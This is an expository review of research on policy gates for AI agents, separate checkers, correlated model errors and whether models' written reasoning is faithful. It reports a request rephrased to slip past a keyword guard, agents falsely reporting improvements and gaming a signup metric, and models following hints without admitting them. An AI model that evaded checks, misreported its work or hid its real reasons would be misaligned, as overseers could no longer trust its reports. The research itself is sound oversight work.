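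The researchers wrote 150 scenarios with reference to EU and Austrian law, 50 each from public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. They compared their gate with OPA and Cedar, two widely available policy engines, and with Gemma 4 31B, an LLM from Google. After they froze all the systems' answers, two people labelled the scenarios independently without seeing them. The two agreed on every label: 80 allow, 20 review and 50 deny.

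| System | Correct answers | Wrongly allowed | Sent to review, though people would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave Govern | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| OPA | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| Cedar | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 | 0 | 1 |

In its other three errors, Gemma sent actions to review that the people would have denied. The paper gives Gemma's rate of needless reviews as 2.7 percent, but that figure counts all four errors. By the paper's definition, the rate is 0.7 percent.

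The fixed rules unnecessarily sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (37.5 percent) to a human. They were no safer than the LLM on the other 70 cases, where neither wrongly allowed an action. With only 70 cases, though, either could still have a true error rate of a few percent. The rules do have advantages against an attacker, because they always give the same answer to the same inputs and persuasive text from the agent cannot change it, but the 150 cases did not measure these advantages.

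The 30 errors came from the designers' reading of the situations, which was stricter than that of the two informed people who labelled the cases. Before those people labelled them, the researchers had given the cases provisional labels and had marked the same 30 for review. All three engines therefore did what their designers intended.

The researchers also ran 60,000 synthetic cases, on which VeriWeave Govern was 98.9 percent accurate and wrongly allowed nothing. This is only weak evidence that the rules are right, because the program that generated the correct answers used the same ideas about evidence and review as the gate. The test is more useful for finding out which parts of the gate matter. When the researchers removed the evidence check, the gate wrongly allowed 28.7 percent of cases.

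That evidence check is less rigid than the rest of the gate. A small statistical model scores each document on features such as its authority, signature and whether it is current, and the gate accepts documents that score above a threshold. The paper argues that removing evidence can never produce a new approval, so an agent gains nothing by hiding documents. This seems wrong if, as the paper describes, the gate also checks whether documents contradict each other. An agent could then withhold a document that contradicts its case, such as the plumber's report in the kitchen claim.

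*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall that extracts the text from each of an agent's tool calls, scans it for signs of risk and then applies configurable policies. Nian and colleagues report that the firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, including attempts to steal data and to use tools without authorisation. It raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which users would not notice because an LLM usually takes at least a second to respond.

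If false alarms are independent, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls per task would trigger at least one in about 45 percent of tasks, often enough for people to notice. The 48 blocked attacks are encouraging, but Aegis can guarantee only that it scans every call routed through it, not that its scan will recognise an attack nobody has thought of. Nian and colleagues sensibly conclude only that such controls are feasible with little overhead.

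Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, use the phrase "by construction" more loosely. They demonstrate an IBM agent with policies at five points, only two of which can stop an action. The Intent Guard blocks forbidden requests before they reach the agent, and Tool Approval pauses the agent until a human confirms a risky tool call. The other three add instructions to the prompt, add advice to tool descriptions, or reformat the answer.

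In the demonstration, the Intent Guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. An attacker then rephrases the request and gets past the guard, because it matches requests by keywords or similarity of meaning. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval stops it. This shows why the check belongs at the tool, where the wording of the request no longer matters. But the system finds risky calls by scanning the agent's code, so the scan has to recognise every way of writing such a call.

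Shlomov and colleagues also report that their policies raised one model's success rate from 75 to 100 percent on 27 insurance tasks and from 49.2 to 82.3 percent on 26 business tasks. These are large gains, but the success rate measures how often the agent completed its task, not how often the policies stopped a forbidden action. Some of the gains came from better instructions, such as warnings about unreliable data sources.

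### The gap between the rules and the facts

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) separates three steps, which are finding the relevant source text, turning it into formal rules and executing those rules. A rule engine guarantees only the last step. If someone formalises a rule incorrectly, the engine will produce the same wrong answer every time. *PolicyBank* (2026) calls this problem a policy gap, meaning that the policy the agent received differs from the one the organisation requires in at least one situation.

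Ideally, one would prove that the formal rules match the written policy. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the two would have to agree on every authorisation decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a practical substitute. The pipeline translates a requirement into a formal rule, translates the rule back into English without access to the original, and compares the two versions. This can catch a rule that is broader or narrower than its source, but it can miss wrong assumptions about the data. Suppose a rule applies to claims of the type "water damage", but the database stores them as "WTR". The rule never matches, and the system reports no error. If the rule is a permission, the gate will block legitimate work and someone will probably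 complain. But if it is a prohibition, a broader permission may let the forbidden action through unnoticed.

A correct rule can still produce a wrong decision if the facts it is applied to are wrong. Suppose the insurer adds a rule to its gate that allows a refusal for seepage only if the cause of the damage is "gradual". The amount of the claim comes from a database, but the cause comes from the model's reading of the photographs and the plumber's report. If the model overlooks the burst joint and enters "gradual", the gate will let a wrong refusal go to the homeowner, and the log will show that the system followed every rule.

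Some requirements are hard to express as rules about facts. For example, the insurer may want its letters to be clear and its reading of the evidence to be fair. A gate can check that a letter cites an exclusion and includes the address for complaints, but it can't check whether the letter's argument is good.

Joshi and colleagues point out that most policy engines can only permit or forbid actions, but real policies also impose duties to do something afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei always registers the duty and sets a deadline. It can't guarantee that the agent sends the notification, so it monitors the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

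### Limiting the model to extraction

Designers can answer part of this criticism by asking the model only for facts instead of a decision. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which reviews documents for compliance with an organisation's policies, gives an LLM narrow true-or-false questions about the text. A separate program then applies formal rules to the answers. For the kitchen claim, the model might answer "Does the plumber's report state that a joint burst?" and "Does the report mention earlier stains?". The rules would then determine what follows from a burst joint and old stains together.

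This makes errors much easier to find, because the homeowner can compare one answer with one sentence in the report instead of checking a page of fluent reasoning. The explanation is also faithful from the answers onwards, because the rules produced the decision from those answers. But the answers can still be wrong. PolicyGuard tests each rule on an example passage, and when the system misses a violation, a repair step has to work out whether the logic or the extraction is at fault.

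This approach is less flexible because someone has to write the questions in advance, and the system will leave out anything they didn't think of. If a neighbour's building work cracked the pipe, the answers may not include that. The needless reviews in the VeriWeave Govern test give some idea of the problems rigid rules can cause.

Vague terms are an even greater problem. The insurance policy covers "sudden" escapes of water. If the designers ask the model "Was the escape sudden?", they treat a judgement as a fact and hand the decision back to the model. Asking whether the leak lasted less than 24 hours gives the model a factual question, but it changes the policy. That may be worthwhile for a simple claim, but the insurer would do better to send the vague question to a person if the claim is disputed.

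### Does the judge have to be outside the system?

Most of these gates would belong to the organisation whose agents they restrict. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that a company cannot govern its own AI, because governing requires two parties, as refereeing and licensing do. Sawaf adds that when a model evaluates itself, any drift in its values also changes the standard by which it judges them. Even if an internal check worked perfectly, outsiders could not independently verify this.

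Sawaf concludes that whatever judges an AI system must be structurally separate from it and must not answer to its operator. Sawaf proposes a layer between the system and its users that inspects everything that passes between them and applies rules written by public authorities. One objection is that only the developer has enough access to oversee a model properly. Sawaf replies that bank supervisors and drug regulators also need inside access, and they get it without working for the companies they supervise.

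A stronger objection is that the argument conflates independence of failure with independence of authority. A checker has independence of failure if it tends to be right where the generator is wrong. It has independence of authority if someone other than the generator's operator controls it. The insurer's 5,000-euro rule has only independence of failure. The insurer controls the rule, but it reads only an amount and an approval from a database, so it can't repeat the model's misreading of the plumber's report. Operating systems similarly restrict programs that run on the same processor, and this works because the programs can't alter the restrictions. Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can be reliable when the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's, but denies that a model judging itself meets this condition. A short set of fixed rules often does meet it.

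Sawaf's argument is more persuasive about authority. A homeowner who thinks the insurer's rules are unfair gains nothing from a gate that enforces them flawlessly, and has good reason to want an outside judge, such as an ombudsman. But this doesn't make internal oversight incoherent, because a superior can be a forum on Bovens's definition. A claims handler who has to justify an approval to a manager is therefore accountable to that manager.

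Moving the judge outside the system also doesn't guarantee that it will catch the system's mistakes. Sawaf calls the proposed layer a "layer of intelligence", and checking free text for harmful content would probably require a model. Even under a different institution's control, that model could make many of the same mistakes as the one it judges.

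## Experiments on whether a separate checker catches errors

Models in one system can make the same mistakes, and the more often they do, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three models answer a yes/no question and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. All three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The models therefore all agree 52 percent of the time (0.512 + 0.008), and when they do, they are wrong about 1.5 percent of the time (0.008/0.52).

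Suppose that in half of the cases something makes all three models give the same answer, such as a misleading sentence in a file they all read. That shared answer is right 80 percent of the time. In the other half, the models err independently, as before. The right-hand column shows the average of the two halves.

| | Independent errors | One shared answer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 65.6% |
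| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Models disagree | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Unanimous answer wrong | 1.5% | 13.7% |

The majority answer loses half of its advantage over a single model, but unanimous answers are affected far more and become about nine times as likely to be wrong. The models also agree more often, so the system looks more certain even though their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

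### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions both answered incorrectly, using more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing randomly among them would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average pair agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

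Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. A designer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less diverse errors than expected.

The chance rate is easy to exceed because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. On a yes/no question it would always be 100 percent, since there is only one wrong answer, so we can't use the 60 percent in the calculation above.

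*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well voting works when models share errors. It gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which model to trust.

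The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. A court that didn't know which model was best at Colombian law would have done well to take the vote. But correlation between the models' errors greatly reduced the benefit of voting. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75 percent of the time, roughly the average here, would produce a correct majority in about 98 percent of cases.

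Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and one had a faulty answer option. A sixteenth model would probably have failed on these questions too, but a copy of the resolution might have helped all the models answer the first two.

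A checker with a different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five graded the same essays, dialogues and other texts, and the study compared their grades with human ones. In the 84 cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. This baseline is more demanding than random choice because it is based on each judge's usual answers on other texts with the same criterion and human grade. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

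Some of these "errors" may be defensible grades, since the human graders often disagreed with one another on the same cases. Combining the judges mainly lowered cost and improved accuracy only a little. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to one of the three LLM judges. This combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with a confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

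### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two checkers accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors. The first term is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. The same formula applies to the three models above. Their shared answers give each pair a correlation of 0.5, so any two models are both wrong in 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12 percent of cases instead of 4 percent.

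Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that classify claims using a model's internal activations instead of its answer. Using the probes lowered the figure to 9.1 percent, almost entirely because they were more accurate. The rate expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, while the amount added by correlation between errors fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

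Pairing models from different families helped even less. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

Switching families could help more when the checkers are more accurate, because as error rates fall, the overlap expected by chance shrinks faster than the overlap due to correlation. If two checkers each accept 5 percent of false claims, both would accept nearly 200 in 10,000 at a correlation of 0.36 and about 150 at 0.26. So if the correlations stayed the same at these lower error rates, switching families would prevent about a quarter of the shared errors.

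These results also limit what readers can learn from disagreement between drafts in the consensus architecture. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the two probes disagreed on only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors. On the rest, both were wrong, and a reader would have had no warning.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. In one method, they asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that do this share an error. On three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and the method gave lower bounds of 2 to 11 percent. It misses shared errors when models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one.

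The researchers also trained a classifier to rank agreed claims by how suspicious they were. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of data and around 65 percent of the time on new datasets. Random ranking would give 50 percent. The classifier could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it would miss too many errors to replace the reviewer.

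### Judges that favour similar models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, cite a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models can recognise their own text and that models which recognise it better prefer it more strongly.

Kim and colleagues found a related effect that doesn't require recognition. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

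Paraphrasing a draft so that the judge can't recognise its own style might reduce self-preference, but it wouldn't reduce shared errors. Both problems could affect the podcast system of Bandara and colleagues, because its reasoning agent runs on the same model as one of its generators.

### Four ways for a reviewer to be independent

A reviewer can be independent in some respects without being a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence:

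- Context: the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work.
- Time: the reviewer makes a single pass, with no memory of earlier reviews.
- Role: the reviewer is not subordinate to the generator, which might lead it to defer.
- Model: the reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 documents in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. Claude and three models from other developers then reviewed the documents in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

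The main result is that one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent), while two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 (42.7 percent). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .006).

Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 may have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the models differed. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That 4-percentage-point advantage could easily be due to chance (p = .184).

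Song scored single reviews by F1, which rewards finding planted errors and penalises false alarms. Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session. It scored 27.1 in the conversation that had produced the work, and GPT-5.4 scored 32.3, but neither difference from the fresh-session score was statistically significant. A second review in the original conversation was significantly worse, at 21.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored only 24.0 despite being a different model from Claude.

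Reviewers from other developers also raised some false alarms. Song attributes about 9 percent of these to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often because the reviewer claimed that some tool or feature did not exist. This classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.

The experiment has serious weaknesses, many of which Song reports. Song is the sole author and used Claude to write the analysis scripts and much of the paper. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can now check that they are genuine. Song excluded one run in which 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the record files. Fourteen failed sessions were originally counted as reviews that found nothing. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was working in, so it may have had access to the answer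 files, although its reviews never mention them.

The main comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. The automatic matcher relied partly on Korean keywords to decide whether a review had found a planted error, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English. Results also varied widely between runs. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs in fresh sessions, and the comparison used the run with 56. Other combinations of runs also favoured mixed pairs on the whole, but they add little evidence because they reuse the same documents and matcher.

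### A reviewer that runs its own tests

Song's reviewers were mostly limited to reading. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work, including some with a reviewer that could run the program. The study tested seven models on selected tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

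In most of the designs, the agent checked its own work when prompted by an instruction at the start, a reminder along the way or a challenge when it tried to finish. The other four used a separate critic that started with a fresh context. The critic received the task and the agent's changes, and in two designs it also received the record of the agent's steps. It ran its own tests and returned its findings to the agent, which then made repairs. The table shows the average gain in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the same agent without the added checks.

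| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Rejection when the agent tries to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

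Without added checks, the agents solved about 55 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, so these gains are useful. The critic was particularly good value. Having the agent recheck its own work cost more, and on Terminal-Bench it generally achieved less. On SWE-bench, the best version of self-checking gained nearly as much as the best critic, but cost about one and a half times the baseline.

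In one task, the critic caught an error that the agent's own tests had missed. The agent had translated a COBOL program into Python. The critic tried a calculation that went below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original left it out. The agent reproduced the problem and fixed it. The agent could have run this test itself but had not done so.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the critic differed from the agent in its model, context and instructions. The gains probably didn't come from greater ability, since the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs about a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive agents. Two of the agents come from the same company as the critic. They gained more than average from it on Terminal-Bench and less than average on SWE-bench, so the results don't consistently suggest that the critic needs to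 come from a different model family.

A weak reviewer helped in this experiment but not in Song's. The tasks and models also differed, but I expect that being able to run the program mattered most, because a weak reviewer may miss a bug when reading the code but will probably notice a failed test.

### Checkers that consult outside facts

Park and Choi tested the importance of outside facts more directly by keeping the agent the same and changing what the checker could consult. The agent edited a web page to persuade more visitors to sign up. A simulator, which the agent could not access, computed the number of signups from features such as the page's size and the number of steps.

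The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56 percent of them signups did not rise. When the system relied on these reports, it kept every change, and signups fell from an average peak of 95 to 77. A stronger model then judged the changes by reading them and the files, with instructions to be critical and reject by default. Of the changes it accepted, 44 percent made signups fall, and it rejected 37.5 percent of the real improvements. When the system used the simulator instead, signups reached 113.

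The simulator succeeded by definition, because the researchers scored the changes with the same simulator. A more informative second task required the page to meet conditions visible in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps. On this task, the same judge accepted no unproductive changes. The judge could therefore apply a clear criterion, but on the first task it lacked information about how the simulated visitors would react, which careful reading could not supply.

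This pilot was small, with three repetitions of six rounds for each arrangement, and it simulated visitors' behaviour with an invented rule. It also shows that an external metric can be the wrong target. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, the simulator counted more signups. The judge rejected such a change because it would add only unverified signups, and a real business might well do the same.

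*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reading transcripts of an agent's attempts with testing the attempts' results, using the same checker model for both. For each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the checker had to pick a successful attempt from five recorded ones. The choice mattered only for the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts. The checker picked correctly on 24 of these when it scored the transcripts, and on 30 when it broke each attempt into claims and tested them against the files the attempt had left behind.

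The real advantage may be smaller. The best published version of transcript scoring, which used a different model, picked correctly on about 28. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed. This rule probably favours their system, which sorts attempts into a few broad verdicts and so is likely to produce more ties than a numerical score.

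A working agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the checker connected and 63 without it. It also solved 45 of 50 tasks about crashing vulnerable software, up from 37, and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, up from 8. But the work took about ten times as long with the checker. The plain agent didn't get that extra time to try again, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the checking.

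The checker also found a fault that the benchmark's own tests had missed. An agent had written a fast program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the program passed the benchmark. After trying 4,083 matrices, the checker found one for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. It saved that matrix, so anyone can repeat the test.

In two of its six mistakes, the checker approved failed attempts because its tests relied on the state the agent had left behind, so the agent's changes had become part of the standard for judging its work. The insurer's gate has the same weakness when it relies on a cause of damage that the agent entered.

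Tests must also be written competently. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models in *VerifierBench* to write checking programs for 222 tasks, then ran these programs on 4,993 correct and incorrect solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of incorrect solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of correct ones. In the records that the researchers analysed in detail, most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, and would therefore score perfectly if only caught errors were counted.

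In one case, a model wrote a program to check solutions to a banking task. The program allowed only the tools on a list, and the list omitted a harmless lookup, so the program rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried to test the program first, but its test solution didn't use the lookup. These rejections resemble the needless reviews that policy gates produce, except that here the same model wrote both the rule and its test.

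Tests in established benchmarks can be faulty too. Yin et al. excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing graders were defective, including all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. On 35 of those 37, the grader counted skipped tests as passes. Zhang et al. and Sun et al. both relied on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If that version has the same fault, some of the successes they counted were not real.

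### Independence, ability or extra computation

None of these experiments gave a system without a separate checker the same amount of compute as the system with one, so we can only roughly estimate how much of the gains came from the checker and how much from the extra compute.

The benefit of using a different model seems small. In Song's experiment, about 10 of the 14 percentage points also separate two GPT-5.4 reviews from two Claude reviews, which suggests that those points came from GPT-5.4's ability or the matcher's bias. Mixing the models could explain the remaining 4 or so, though its true effect could be zero. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families helped by about one point with one type of probe and not at all with the other.

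Extra computation also explains part of the gain. A second fresh review by the same model raised Claude's count from 56 errors to 64, about 5 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a second round of review by the critic raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7 to 65.6 percent, but four rounds reached only 66.1. Computation can't explain the whole gain there, though, because the agents that rechecked their own work after a rejection cost more and generally improved less. A fresh context and a new set of tests seem to help in themselves, although cost is an imperfect measure of computation when the critic is a cheaper model.

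A separate checker is therefore most likely to help when it gathers evidence that the generator lacked or overlooked. In the kitchen case, the second model read the same file as the first, including the remark about old stains, and this arrangement has the weakest support. A checker that had to ask the plumber whether the burst joint caused the damage would bring in new evidence.

The results for coding agents may not carry over to insurance claims. A coding agent's checker can run the program, which often shows within minutes whether it works. No comparable test can show whether water damage was sudden or gradual, and the insurer may discover its mistake only if the homeowner complains.

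## Experiments on whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even if a checker catches most errors, the homeowner still doesn't know why the insurer's agent proposed a refusal. As an explanation, a separated system can offer the homeowner the reasoning the model wrote, a comparison of several models' outputs, or a report compiled from the execution trace. The written reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. A comparison can be faithful to the outputs it compares, and a compiled report to the events in the trace, but either can still leave out the cause of the answer.

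### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so the most common test supplies one:

1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to B, because the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

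A model can also choose B by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, makes this less likely by using open-ended questions and hints that point to wrong answers. It keeps only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

The newest large test adapts the method to agents, which get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts, many about contested questions such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt included evidence of the user's preference, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some of this evidence stated the preference directly, while the rest left the model to infer it from material such as emails. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often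 the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. If the insurer's agent uses a tool to look up a homeowner's earlier claims, its reasoning may therefore be least informative about the influence of those claims.

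Some of the matches may be coincidences, though, because each question had two sides and 43 to 58 percent of the answers that took a position matched the user's preference, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the sign. But if preferences from tools simply affected the models less, more of those matches would be luck, and there would be no influence to report in the reasoning.

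The researchers also instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the difference between tools and user messages on seven models. On four of these, however, the difference narrowed mostly because the models more often followed preferences in the user's message without recording that they had done so.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the standard test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The study used 498 multiple-choice questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The models followed the hint in 10,276 cases and acknowledged it in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and was 79.4 percent for hints from a stolen answer key but only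 35.5 percent for hints that the model had given the hinted answer before.

The best-known earlier study is by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Young, they found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion in the prompt 59 percent of the time, while its counterpart without that training did so only 7 percent of the time. The models switched answers in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases with a hint and in 1 to 5 percent without one, so chance explains some but not most of the switches.

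### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39, 59 and 74.8 percent in these three studies, the last in Young's. The hints differed, and Young notes that those in *Lie to Me* were more explicit than Anthropic's. The studies also applied different standards. Chua and Evans told their judge, another LLM, to count reasoning only if it described the hint's effect on the answer, not if it merely repeated the hint.

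The choice of standard can change the measured rate a great deal, even on the same cases. Young scored all the cases in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "expert believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The overall rate was 69.7 percent with the first method and 82.6 percent with the second. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9 and 97.3 percent.

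The published scores contradict Young's conclusion that the models' rankings are stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B from third to ninth. A designer couldn't safely use these scores to choose between those two models. Young also had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

Misleading hints may also be unrepresentative. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If this pattern holds generally, tests whose hints point to wrong answers overstate how often models mention ordinary influences.

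*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that training a model to score better on one of these tests improves a particular proxy for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

### Reasoning that the reader never sees

Many systems show users only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to that hint.

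| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. It is the larger version of gpt-oss, which Bandara and colleagues name as the reasoning agent in their consensus system.

The true difference is probably smaller. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. The questions also asked for a single choice, so the models had little occasion to discuss the hint in their answers. Still, a system that stores only the answers, or passes only them to its checker, leaves out the text most likely to reveal the hint's influence.

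### Editing the reasoning and reversing the question

Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then having the model continue to an answer. If an inserted mistake makes no difference, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Young cites an early study of this kind by Lanham and colleagues, who found that how much Claude models' reasoning influenced their answers varied substantially between tasks. Later steps may matter less. Young also cites work by Ye and colleagues in which steps had diminishing influence once the model was 70 to 85 percent of the way through its reasoning.

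The insurer could replace "the stains show a slow leak" in the agent's reasoning with "the joint burst overnight". If the agent still proposes a refusal, the stains were probably not the deciding reason. If it proposes payment, that step affected the decision. But the agent may have emphasised the stains because of the homeowner's earlier claims, and this test wouldn't reveal that.

Another test is to ask a question and its reverse. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions, with no planted hints, to 15 leading models and one baseline. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, correctly reasoning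 that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second 126 times out of 200. In the printed example, it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other.

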